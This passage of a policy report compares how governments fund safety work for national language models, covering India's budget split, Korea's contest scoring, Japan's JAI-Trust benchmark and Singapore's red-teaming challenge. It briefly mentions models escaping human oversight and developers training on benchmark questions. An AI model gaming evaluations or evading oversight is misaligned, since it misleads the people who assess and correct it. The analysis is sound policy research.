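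Safety was therefore a more visible part of India's public message than of Korea's launches. But a government can host a discussion of safety without testing its own models. A summit also gives a deadline to developers who want to show something new, which may be why Linagora released Lucie shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. Such a deadline makes delay more awkward, but it doesn't prove that a team skipped tests.

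### Large-scale risks in sovereignty debates

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance held a workshop on 17 June 2026 with experts from civil society, industry and universities. Their memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, draws on the workshop and the organisations' own research. It concludes that sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies are mostly about dependence, the extraction of local value, concentrated markets and subordination to larger states. Cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents beyond human control have not been central, because many people in these debates see them as remote or less urgent.

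The United States had just given these countries a new reason to worry about dependence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Carnegie and Stanford memo, which refers to the blocking of Anthropic's Fable model, says the incident drew attention to dangerous capabilities. But the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch" rather than concern about a potentially dangerous model. This strengthened the case for sovereignty, and countries took the incident as a reason to build more models of their own.

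The memo usefully summarizes what well-informed people think the debate is about, and it is consistent with Chatham House's list. It doesn't count speeches or budgets, so it can't show how often ministries mention safety or how much they spend on it. The workshop was held only five days after the block, so the discussion of foreign reactions relied on first impressions. The finding also covers only large cross-border risks, not everyday harms such as bad medical advice.

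The memo also reports that many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. This finding fits the explanation that small budgets or inexperience cause weak safety work.

The memo suggests that priorities could change once powerful models spread and cause serious harm, for example to critical infrastructure. Korea is a partial test, because Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 made Korean officials more worried about AI and cybersecurity. They responded mainly by seeking more capability. Lee reported that Bae told parliament Korea needed the frontier project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. In July the government also announced a security-focused model for the public sector, again partly to reduce dependence, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. Greater concern about a risk can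 therefore lead a government to build a stronger model before it pays for more tests of the models it has.

### Promises of trust and safety

The Korean government promises safety, but usually separately from its promise to build a model. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026) summarises the government's list of 123 national tasks. Support for a domestic model appears under a task about using AI better than any other country, while AI ethics, safety and trust appear to belong to a separate task about social welfare. The science ministry is responsible for both tasks, so it could combine them, but a model team could complete the first without contributing to the second.

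The action plan makes more specific promises:

| Promise | Responsible body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A system for continuous checks of domestic AI models | Science ministry | End of 2026 |
| Red teaming for safety and privacy in the public sector, with security firms and ethical hackers | National Intelligence Service | Mid-2027 |
| More investment in AI, quantum and other security technology, up to about 3 per cent of the research budget | Science ministry | End of 2030 |
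| Help to build safety, fairness and responsibility into the national model from an early stage | Health ministry | None |

These promises are better evidence than a minister's speech because outsiders can check whether the bodies keep them. Their scope is less clear. The continuous checks are in a chapter on cybersecurity, so they may cover hacking and data leaks but not harmful answers. Of the four promises, only the health ministry's directly concerns how developers build the national model, and it has no deadline or budget.

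SK Telecom's team had already supplied its A.X K1 model for defence use by August 2026, according to Money Today, although the public-sector red-teaming system may not exist until mid-2027. The armed forces may have tested the model themselves. The same newspaper reported that LG's team won credit in the August evaluation for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, so the judges did consider safety.

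Two other passages in the action plan show that officials understand why safety work can be neglected. One says that companies often give security low priority because the cost is immediate and the benefit comes later. The other says that developers should have had enough time between the final rules of Korea's AI Basic Act and its start date in January 2026 to invest in trust and safety, and that the government first considered postponing the law. More time might have led to better safety work, but a postponement alone would not have required developers to do it.

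### How to tell whether words change spending

A government that talks about catching up may spend a lot or a little on safety, and one that talks about trust may fund very little safety work. Comparing Korea's two programmes would be a better test than reading its speeches. The same ministry runs both, and some companies may take part in both, but the frontier project aims to catch up with world leaders while the older project is turning towards industrial uses. If the goal of catching up crowds out safety work, the frontier project is likely to devote a smaller share of its staff and budget to safety than the older one. Even an equal share might be too little, because the frontier project's more capable models carry higher risk.

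Researchers could also check whether teams test less before launching a model at a ceremony or summit than before an ordinary release. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Switzerland presents Apertus as an open model that outsiders can audit, and Korea presents its models as national champions, but the programmes also differ in size, staff and competition.

All these tests need figures that developers rarely publish. Under its 2026 work plan, Korea plans to make public how much each company invests in information security and how many people work on it. The ministry could ask its model teams for the same two figures on safety.

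## What public budgets set aside for safety

A ministry can promise safety without spending anything, but funding it leaves less money for other things. India is the best place to examine that choice because in March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a single programme with separate parts for computing power, models and safety.

### India's 0.2 per cent

The IndiaAI Mission may spend ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply to parliament by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gives the split, and the percentages are calculated from it.

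| Component | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, which funds domestic models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety allocation was worth about $2.5 million when the cabinet approved it. Overheads and contingency receive five times as much as safety, and compute receives 223 times as much. The ministry's grant to BharatGen is 48 times as large as the safety allocation.

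Part of the gap comes from what the safety pillar pays for. The cabinet decision, published on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, lists tools, self-assessment checklists, guidelines and governance frameworks. Checklists cost far less than GPUs, so there is little reason to expect similar budgets. But the decision doesn't require either the safety pillar or the innovation centre to test the models the centre funds.

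The absolute amount is also small. If a safety specialist cost 4 million rupees a year with overheads (an invented figure), the whole allocation would pay for about ten specialists for five years. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 model proposals for support, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The allocation would therefore cover about one specialist for every two models, with nothing left for tools or research.

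### Revisions, spending and projects

The allocation doesn't seem to have changed since 2024. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the same split, and the personal website veda.ng reports that a ministry reply of 13 February 2026 did too. The sum for compute also stayed the same, although the government was offering 38,000 GPUs by December 2025 instead of the 10,000 it first planned.

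Actual spending is far below the plan. In its report on the ministry's 2026–27 budget, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology gives these figures for the whole Mission, in crores of rupees:

| Financial year | First budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

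By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the Mission had spent about ₹276 crore, or 2.7 per cent of its five-year total. The ministry asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026–27 and received half. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026) also finds that the Mission has used less than half of its allocation since its launch.

The committee's table has no breakdown by pillar. If safety had received its planned share of the money spent, it would have had about 5.4 million rupees over almost two years, little more than one specialist's annual salary at the invented rate above. The true figure could be higher, since research projects can start sooner than large computing contracts.

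Compute seems to have taken most of the money so far. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of the compute subsidies, which it puts at over ₹1,100 crore, went to domestic generative models. The report describes this sum as disbursed, but the sum is four times the Mission's recorded spending, so it probably includes subsidies that the government had approved but not yet paid. The percentage still means that the compute pillar is largely a second source of support for models, on top of the innovation centre. Takshashila also observes that the other pillars seem to get little attention in funding.

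The safety pillar has nevertheless produced some activity. By December 2024 the ministry had selected eight projects:

| Lead institution | Subject |
|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget particular data |
| IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data to reduce bias |
| NIT Raipur | Bias in health care systems |
| DIAT Pune, with the company Mindgraph | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
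| IIT Delhi, with partners | Machine learning that protects privacy |
| IIIT Delhi, with a government telecoms centre | Tools to assess fairness |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, with the same telecoms centre | Track-LLM, for testing the transparency and risks of language models |

Judging by their titles, only the Jodhpur and Amrita projects deal specifically with generative models. The others could help a bank or a hospital as much as a chatbot developer. None of the titles is about red teaming or training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

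A second round drew more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), and the ministry chose five. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but a shortage of applicants did not keep the pillar small. The pillar's entire budget, split equally among the 13 projects, would come to about ₹1.6 crore ($190,000) each. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) lists the IndiaAI Safety Institute under the same pillar, so the projects may have to share this money with the institute.

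None of the 12 model developers that the bureau names is a listed recipient in the first round, although some of the universities may also belong to the BharatGen consortium. The targets for 2025–26 also separate safety from models. The safety targets are an ethical AI framework and eight tools. The model targets include hackathons, data in 12 languages and an improvement in the models' "parameters", but no safety test. India may well deliver the eight tools without any of its funded developers using one. It would then have kept its promise, and in that sense would not have underinvested.

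### Safety work under other labels

The 0.2 per cent figure is still a poor estimate of public spending on safety work, because a developer can pay for red teamers or examples of good refusals from an ordinary model grant without anyone recording it as safety spending. The next table adds the full safety pillar to what developers would spend if they used various shares of the innovation centre's money this way.

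| Developers' safety share | Total for safety, ₹ crore | Share of the Mission |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 119 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 218 | 2.1% |

If developers spent about 1 per cent of this money on safety, they would match the whole safety pillar. Unlabelled safety spending could therefore easily exceed the labelled amount, but the budget doesn't show how large it is. The datasets pillar could also fund safety data, though the government says its purpose is to open up non-personal data for start-ups and researchers.

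The percentage also depends on what else is in the programme. If the Mission's computing costs halved, safety's share would rise from 0.20 to 0.25 per cent without any extra safety work. The safety pillar's budget is about 1 per cent of the innovation centre's. This comparison is fairer because it excludes scholarships and start-up finance, but it also excludes the GPU subsidies that most developers depend on.

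The comparison is harder for South Korea, Japan, France and the UAE. In Korea, the model programme and the safety institute are separate. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* page, the institute defines risks that need national attention, works out evaluation methods with companies and universities, and builds test datasets and tools. The institute also helps score the national model teams. But the page gives no budget to compare with the roughly 200 billion won that the government first planned to spend on the models.

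Japan funds models through METI's GENIAC programme and has an AI Safety Institute for evaluation. Comparing only those two budgets would leave out NII, a public research institute that has paid for both safety tests and its own models.

In France and the UAE, the share of public support that goes to safety is hard to define because of the form the support takes. France supported BLOOM with a grant of supercomputer time, which has no budget line for staff. In the UAE, any safety work on Falcon would be part of its state-owned institute's general spending. An outsider would need the institute's internal accounts to separate out the safety spending, and even those might not record it.

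### JAI-Trust, Japan's shared benchmark

In the summer of 2025, NII's centre for large language models held a safety symposium. Developers and researchers there agreed that Japan needed safety benchmarks built by the whole community. That autumn, about 60 people attended the founding meeting of the project now called JAI-Trust.

The project's leader, 関根 (2026), writes in *JAI-Trust* that developers shouldn't simply write their own tests, because they find it difficult to evaluate their own models and doing so may be dishonest. A single organisation also struggles to set reliable standards for every field in which people use AI. The project therefore aims to publish concrete criteria, data and tools, on the view that no one can impose a definition of safety.

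NII's centre paid for most of the project's work in fiscal 2025. Since April 2026 the project has run under Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose duties already included evaluation. Sekine holds posts at both. Someone comparing the two budgets might conclude that the model developer had cut safety spending and the institute had raised it, even if the same people were doing the same work.

Much of the work appears in neither budget. Participants are mostly volunteers from companies, universities and government bodies, and their employers presumably bear most of the cost through salaries. The project spends its own money on computing, data and tools. In May 2026, the channel for active members had 122 people. Ten working groups cover subjects such as bias, false information, jailbreaks, data leaks and robots, with leaders from NTT, Mitsubishi Electric and the accounting firm EY, among others.

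The group building the shared test platform had to decide how much to reveal. In its slides, *評価プラットフォーム* (2026), it compares four designs. Publishing the questions and the scoring tool is the most transparent, but developers could then train their models on the questions. Asking developers to upload their models makes comparison easy, but rules out models available only through an online interface. Connecting the group's server to a model that the developer runs would require the developer to set up a server too.

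It chose the remaining design, in which the developer runs a small program on its own computer. The program fetches a prompt from the project's server, passes it to the model and sends back the answer. The server mixes in dummy prompts and returns only a final result, so the developer can't tell which prompts counted or how the server scored each answer. This partly solves the problem of teams training on a fixed list of test questions, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the scoring is fair.

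By May 2026 the group had a working prototype and had tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and a small Qwen model, using questions from AnswerCarefully, an NII safety dataset. In late April the group still didn't know its budget, and had permission to use only ¥300,000 (about $2,000) of cloud computing in advance. One member had written in January that the project had far too few people. The same member wondered whether the state might be more willing to support the project if it took the stance of "protecting Japan". This was only a note in a planning document, but it suggests that people doing safety work may also see national sentiment as a way to get money.

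関根 compares India's safety pillar with Britain's AI Security Institute, which started with £100 million for two years and has about 100 staff, many of them engineers. At early 2024 exchange rates, that is roughly fifty times the pillar's budget, for a shorter period. Indian salaries are much lower, so the difference in the work funded would be smaller. Britain's institute also evaluates the most advanced models, whoever builds them, so its budget is a poor guide to what a country should spend on safety for its own national model.

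JAI-Trust may also put less pressure on developers than its technical quality would allow. The platform group is considering hiding models' names in comparisons, because a published ranking could advertise one organisation or damage another. Anonymity may make developers more willing to take part, since a bad result wouldn't embarrass them. But a ministry that saw only anonymous results couldn't tell which of its grant holders had done badly.

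### Singapore's red teaming challenge

Singapore used public money to organise testers from several countries. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence held a red teaming challenge online and in person. Participants looked for multilingual and multicultural bias across nine countries and languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first exercise of its kind to focus on Asia and the Pacific.

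One argument for more red teaming by public bodies is that most people who can do it at scale work for the large AI laboratories. Smaller companies that build on a laboratory's model may be unable to run such tests, or may trust that the model is already safe. A public exercise can also recruit people who know how a particular society talks and what it finds offensive. One American exercise, open to any adult resident, enrolled 457 people to attack three models. A small national developer could hardly hire that many testers.

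Data from the Singapore exercise also helped to build benchmarks, and the partners developed a method that other governments could use. Such shared data is a public good, and it could be especially useful to a team like SEA-LION's, which works in languages with few good tests. But the cost would most likely appear in IMDA's budget, so the SEA-LION project's accounts would understate the safety work that its developers could draw on.

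Kennedy and colleagues include staff of both IMDA and Humane Intelligence, so this is largely the organisers' own account of the Singapore challenge. It is brief and omits the challenge's cost and the models' failure rates. A single exercise also covers only the model versions available at the time.

### Money that doesn't reach the model team

Counting institutes and shared tests as safety spending can make a country look more careful than its developers are. For example, a tester can find that a model explains how to commit fraud when asked in Tamil. The developer then needs someone to write new training examples, fine-tune the model again, and check that it still answers harmless questions about banking. A safety institute's budget doesn't pay for that person. If the developer has nobody free to do the work, more testing will find more faults that don't get fixed.

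Safety institutes also do work that has little to do with national models. The Korean institute's examples of serious risks are models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight. These risks matter most for the strongest systems, many of which are foreign. Counting the institute's whole budget as safety spending on Korea's own models would therefore overstate that spending.

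Public testing could lead developers to do less safety work themselves. A team that expects an institute to test its model may skip its own red teaming, especially if the funder asks only for a benchmark score. There is no direct evidence that this has happened in Korea or Japan. The risk is lower if developers receive the results early enough to act on them and face a penalty if they don't.

India's safety pillar has the same weakness on a smaller scale. IIT Jodhpur may find a good way to remove private data from a trained model, but Sarvam's users will benefit only if the company's engineers have the time and a reason to apply it. The number of funded developers using any of the 13 projects' tools would therefore be a better measure of the pillar's effect than its share of the budget.

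## What grant milestones reward

A developer has more reason to fix a fault that testers find if its next round of support depends on the fix. Milestones, the results a team must deliver by a set date to keep its support, are therefore good evidence of what a ministry will pay for. South Korea's contest is the easiest to examine because the ministry published the detailed scores after a team that lost its place asked for them.

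### The January round and the independence rule

In January 2026 the Korean science ministry scored five teams out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for up to 35, and 49 professional users, including heads of AI start-ups, for up to 25. According to Digital Today, 20 of the benchmark points came from 13 well-known international tests, 10 from tests that compared each team's model with the foreign model it was trying to match, and 10 from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body. Safety was part of the NIA test, along with mathematics, knowledge, long texts and reliability, and the Korea AI Safety Institute helped to assess it.

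LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two. NC AI scored too low, and Naver Cloud was among the top four on points but failed a separate check of its model's independence.

The project notice defined an independent model as one that a Korean developer designs and pre-trains itself, which ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Teams could use open-source components but had to reset their parameters and train them again. Naver had used ready-made video and audio encoders, which turn pictures and sound into a form a language model can process. Digital Today later reported that the encoders' parameters came from Alibaba's Qwen and that Naver had left them unchanged. The encoders had no licence restrictions, but The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports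 that the ministry still considered the minimum requirement unmet. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to rejoin.

One of Korea's largest internet companies lost its place because of two components of its model, even though the model had scored well enough to stay. The published rules had no provision for removing a company in the same way over a bad safety result.

The independence check had a technical, a policy and an ethical side, none of which concerned harm to users. The policy side dealt with keeping control of the model in any situation, partly to prevent leaks of state secrets. The ethical side dealt with obeying licences and disclosing what the developers had borrowed.

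The rule also leaves teams with more safety work, because a model trained from scratch does not inherit an existing model's training to refuse harmful requests. The ministry therefore ruled out the easiest way to reach a basic level of safety but did not require teams to reach it another way.

The ministry checked independence again in August, as a minimum condition. A column by a Sejong University professor, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, describes this as a change from January, when independence was a scored item, but reports from January already describe a minimum condition. Both accounts may be partly right, since the January experts also considered independence when they scored each team's technical ability. In August, too, the experts gave points for technical originality. Independence therefore counted both as a pass/fail condition and in the weighted score, while safety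 counted only in the score.

### The August scores

For the second round, the ministry replaced the international tests with the Artificial Analysis index, worth 25 points, and raised the NIA test from 10 points to 15. The experts kept their 35 points. Professional users now had 15, and 185 members of the public had the other 10. Motif Technologies, a start-up that had filled the vacant place in February, competed with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results:

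| Team | Index (25) | NIA test (15) | Experts (35) | Professional users (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Motif lost its place despite having by far the highest index score. It scored 4.1 points higher than LG on the index, but 4.8 lower with the two groups of users, 2.4 lower with the experts and 0.1 lower on the NIA test. Motif objected that users who knew which company had made each model might have favoured the famous companies.

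The ministry released these figures reluctantly. It named only the three surviving teams on 18 August and added the best score in each category two days later. It published the remaining scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed, according to 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

Before that, Park (2026), in *[Op-Ed] Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, had complained that outsiders could not see how the ministry converted index scores into contest points. The published figures fit dividing the index score by four. Motif's 47.4 became 11.9, and LG's 31.0 became 7.8. A 12-point lead on the index, very large for models of this kind, was therefore worth 3.0 points in the contest.

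### How many points safety was worth

The published scores don't show how much weight the NIA test gave to safety, and reports differ on how many areas it covered. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* lists seven, including safety. Kim's report of the detailed scores lists eight, with "social safety" as a separate area.

The raw totals don't settle the question. Upstage had 732.4 raw points on the NIA test and SK Telecom had 728.7, yet after conversion SK Telecom was ahead by 13.4 to 13.3. If every area had counted equally, Upstage would have stayed ahead. Some areas probably counted for more than others, and safety could have been one of the heavier or one of the lighter ones. The best that an outsider can do is try several assumptions:

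| Assumption about the 15-point test | Points for safety |
|---|---|
| Seven equal areas, one of them safety | 2.1 |
| Safety is a fifth of the test | 3.0 |
| Eight equal areas, counting safety and social safety | 3.8 |
| Eight equal areas, counting reliability as well | 5.6 |

Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below assume that safety's share is a fifth, or 3 points. Safety would have had that share in January if the five areas named then had counted equally.

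Safety could also earn points from the experts, who could award up to 10 of their 35 points for development strategy and technology. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif’s Rejection*, lists five items under this heading, the last of which is technology for making safe and reliable models. If the five items were weighted equally, this one would be worth 2 points. The experts may also have rewarded safety under other headings, since Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, report that LG got high marks for its system for assuring reliability.

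The index adds little to safety's share of the score. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) lists its nine tests, which cover office work, banking tasks, coding, science, long texts and factual knowledge. None measures harmful answers, although the knowledge test checks how often a model makes things up. On these assumptions, safety was worth about 5 points out of 100.

### What a weak safety score would have cost

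Safety was worth at most 3 points on the NIA test. LG, the lowest-placed survivor, finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so it would have survived even with no safety points. Losing 3 points would have left it with 66.0, just ahead of Motif's 65.8.

The result for a halved score holds under most of the other assumptions. If the experts had also halved their 2 points for safe technology, the total loss would have been 2.5 points, or 2.9 with social safety included, both less than the gap. The loss would have exceeded the gap, at 3.8 points, only if reliability counted as safety and the experts had also halved their marks.

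However, no team knew in advance how large the gap would be, and even a criterion with a small weight can decide a close contest. Only 0.7 points separated first place from second, and 0.9 separated second from third. The next round has two places for three teams. If the August round had also had only two, Upstage would have lost its place to LG if it had scored 1.5 points lower.

But 1.5 points earned elsewhere count just as much, such as those from a six-point rise on the index. A team that wants to survive will look for the points that take the least work. The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on the NIA test. If they did as well on safety as on the rest of the test, an average team could have gained only about 0.4 more points from safety. A rise of less than two points on the index would have earned as much. The teams averaged 9.48 of the 25 points awarded for the index, which left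 more than 15 to gain. In the multitask model, effort depends on the reward for doing a little more, and for safety that reward was close to zero.

High scores on the NIA test could mean that the models really are safe in Korean, or that the test was too easy. 안 favours a version of the second explanation. All four models did well on a familiar Korean test and poorly on an unfamiliar foreign one, which suggests to 안 that their abilities don't carry over well to new tests. But Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, calls the NIA test confidential, so the teams could not simply have trained on its questions. The best and worst teams' total scores differed by only 0.7 points. Unless their safety scores differed much more than that, a ministry can't use the test to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A harder test may follow, since 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드]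 ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports that the Korean safety institute is building a national system for safety evaluation.

LG's results show how a weighted score offsets one strength against another. LG did relatively well on safety in the NIA test but placed only third overall. Its model ranked ninth in the world at avoiding made-up answers, according to Han and Kim, but had the lowest index score of the four teams.

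The user ratings could even have worked against safety. Professionals and members of the public rated each model from 1 to 5, and the ministry multiplied the professionals' average by three and the public's by two. If both groups had rated a model 0.3 lower, it would have lost 1.5 points, as many as if its safety score had been halved. Refusing too many harmless requests could easily lower a model's ratings that much, but helping with fraud would hardly affect them, because few testers would ask for that. There is no evidence that any team weakened its model's refusals for this reason, but the scoring gave teams a reason to worry more about refusing too much than about refusing too little.

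### Six months at a time

The ministry revises its development goals every six months, an approach it calls a "moving target". *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry adjusts the evaluation criteria just as often.

| Round | Development | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | From August 2025, with models on show in December | January 2026: five teams become three |
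| Second | January to June 2026 (Motif: February to July) | August 2026: four teams become three |
| Third | From August 2026 | Early 2027: three teams become two |

The actual schedule differed slightly from the plan. *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력* (서, 2026) reports that the three older teams had submitted their models by mid-July, while Motif intended to submit by the end of the month. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) gives early 2027 as the date of the final selection, which again leaves about half a year for the third round.

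In that time a team has to prepare its data, pre-train a very large model, turn it into an assistant and put it on a website for the testers. If pre-training takes a month longer than planned, the team can't move the deadline, so the month probably comes out of post-training and testing, which include most of the safety work. Motif built a model with 314 billion parameters in five months with 30 people and about 700 GPUs, according to 안. Such a small team is unlikely to have many people free for red teaming.

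Support also grows each round. Each team received about 500 GPUs in the second half of 2025 and 768 in the first half of 2026, and the ministry plans about 1,000 for the third round. A team that loses its place gives up more computing power than it has received so far.

Changes in the tests add to the pressure. In January LG scored 24.4 out of 30 on the two sets of international benchmarks, and no team beat it on either set. In August it came last on the index that replaced them. The ministry used criteria that Artificial Analysis had announced only in late June, when the three older teams' development period was ending, which made it harder to train for the test. But a team that has just fallen from first to last has good reason to assign its staff to capability work.

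When the second round began, the ministry had also not published its detailed rules on independence, and an official at one of the companies told Digital Today that this made it hard to decide on a direction for development. A pass/fail condition with unclear limits can take up a lot of a team's attention, because failing it disqualifies the team. A pass/fail condition on safety could have the same effect unless the ministry defined it early.

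The ministry defends its criteria by pointing out that it drew them up with the teams, none of which objected to the final version. This was fair to the companies, but it also let them help decide what the ministry would measure. A team has little reason to ask for a harder safety test unless it expects to do better on it than its rivals. In its account of these talks, the ministry doesn't mention anyone who spoke for the people a model might harm.

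### How the teams responded

There are signs that teams take the weights into account. After the first round, the ministry raised the points related to usability from 10 to 15. In July, *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'* (유, 2026) reported that the industry expected industrial use and commercial potential to count for more, and that the teams were concentrating on real use cases as well as on better models. The teams also demonstrated their services.

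In a more striking example from 안, Upstage agreed to buy a stake in the company that runs Daum, a Korean web portal. It signed a memorandum in January and a contract in May, and one of its stated reasons was to bring its national model to the public. The August experts then listed the link with Daum among Upstage's strengths. 안 thinks the main motive was probably to make the company look bigger before its stock market listing, so the contest doesn't fully explain the deal. Even so, the deal suggests that points for usability can influence much larger decisions than who works on red teaming next month.

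This is the best available evidence for the multitask explanation in Korea, but it is indirect. It shows companies doing more of what earns points, though finding out whether they also do less safety work would require figures on staff time before and after the change.

Awarding points for wide use also increases the safety work a model needs. Fifteen of the experts' points were for a model's wider effects and the team's plans to contribute to the economy. According to Park, the experts praised SK Telecom for supplying a model to the defence sector and for trials in law and tax. The rules therefore rewarded teams for riskier uses of their models without requiring more safety to match.

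안 defends Motif's elimination by arguing that the contest was closer to public procurement than to a competition for the best model, because the government needed organisations with enough capital, staff and customers to run a service for years. This is a reasonable reading, but it makes the treatment of safety harder to defend, because a government buying trains or medicines doesn't let a supplier make up for poor safety with good customer service.

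The public argument after August was mostly about model performance and usability. Park complained that only 40 of the 100 points measured the model's performance, and counted safety and trust frameworks among the business plans that made up much of the rest. The experts quoted by 서 (2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* mainly wanted more varied benchmarks and clearer measures of usability. If the ministry listens only to these critics, safety's share of the points could well shrink.

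### Deliverables in Japan, India and France

Japan supports national models under two quite different sets of rules. One governs GENIAC, a program whose computing support comes through NEDO, a public agency for industrial research. NEDO describes in its project sheets what each company will deliver. The AI company ABEJA, for example, is to make two language models, with up to 50 billion and up to 10 billion parameters. The larger should lead the world on certain business tasks, and the smaller should combine usable performance with low running costs. ABEJA will also publish some of its source code and know-how.

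None of these deliverables is about safety. The sheet is a one-page summary, so the full agreement may require safety work. ABEJA starts from an existing model, so its own model may inherit some refusals. It also plans to keep the post-trained model private, so it can still correct faults after release.

NII, the public institute that makes LLM-jp, works under an education ministry programme whose stated purpose is to make generative models transparent and reliable. The institute's director says in *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告* (黒橋, 2026) that the project aims at more than a high-performing model. It publishes its training data and methods so that researchers can study how language models work, and it trains new researchers. In July 2026 it had 149 people, 60 of them research assistants.

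A team with this mandate can spend a month on safety without losing ground in a contest. The team also had a reason to start the work that became JAI-Trust, and a company with ABEJA's list of deliverables would not have had that reason. But transparency doesn't guarantee safety. Outsiders can examine a model whose training data is public, but the model may still explain how to commit fraud. Comparing LLM-jp with GENIAC models of similar size would be a useful test of the theory, because the two funders belong to the same government but reward different things. The test would be imperfect, since NII is a public institute and most GENIAC developers are companies.

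India's rules appear to be closer to GENIAC's than to Korea's. The government supports 20 proposals side by side instead of narrowing them to two, so a developer that spends time on safety doesn't lose its place to a rival. But the 2025–26 targets include no safety test, so a developer could meet them without doing any safety work. The scoring sheets that officials used to choose the 20 proposals would be better evidence, because officials can reward a good safety plan even if nobody later checks whether the developer carried it out.

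France gave BLOOM and Lucie time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Lucie also had support from France 2030. A grant of machine time pressures a team to use its hours before they expire, rather than to outrank a rival every six months. Those hours are most useful for pre-training and can't be used to hire safety staff, so the team may neglect safety even though no rule rewards it for doing so. As in India, the selectors' scores would show whether a safety plan helped an applicant for France 2030 money.

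### The comparison with private investors

Supporters of the Korean programme can reply that any safety score is more than most private investors require. The Artificial Analysis index gives this reply some support. Start-ups use such rankings to attract customers and capital, and the index does not test for harmful answers. A company that cared only about its place on the index would have no reason to do safety work, but in the Korean contest the same company could earn about 5 points for it. The ministry also brought in a public safety institute to help with the assessment.

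The reply is weaker as a defence of the amount. Besides investors, a private company faces pressure from customers, who can leave, and from victims, who can sue. A ministry also has reason to ask for more than an investor does, because it is supposed to count harm to all residents.

For companies such as SK Telecom and LG, the contest adds to these commercial pressures. It would reduce their safety work only if its rewards for capability and usability drew staff away from that work faster than its safety points attracted them. One way to check is to compare the eliminated teams, Naver Cloud (January 2026) and Motif (August), with the three comparable Korean teams still in the contest. If the eliminated teams now test the safety of their new models more thoroughly than the remaining teams do, the contest was probably holding safety work back. If they test less thoroughly, the programme's supporters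 have a good case that it encourages safety work.

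## BLOOM, Falcon and Lucie

The teams behind BLOOM, Falcon and Lucie had state support but did not face a knockout contest like Korea's. Their work helps show how much state-backed teams do on safety when no domestic rival is about to replace them. All three published detailed papers, so outsiders can compare the computing time they used with what they did about harmful answers.

### BLOOM: ethics in the data and the licence

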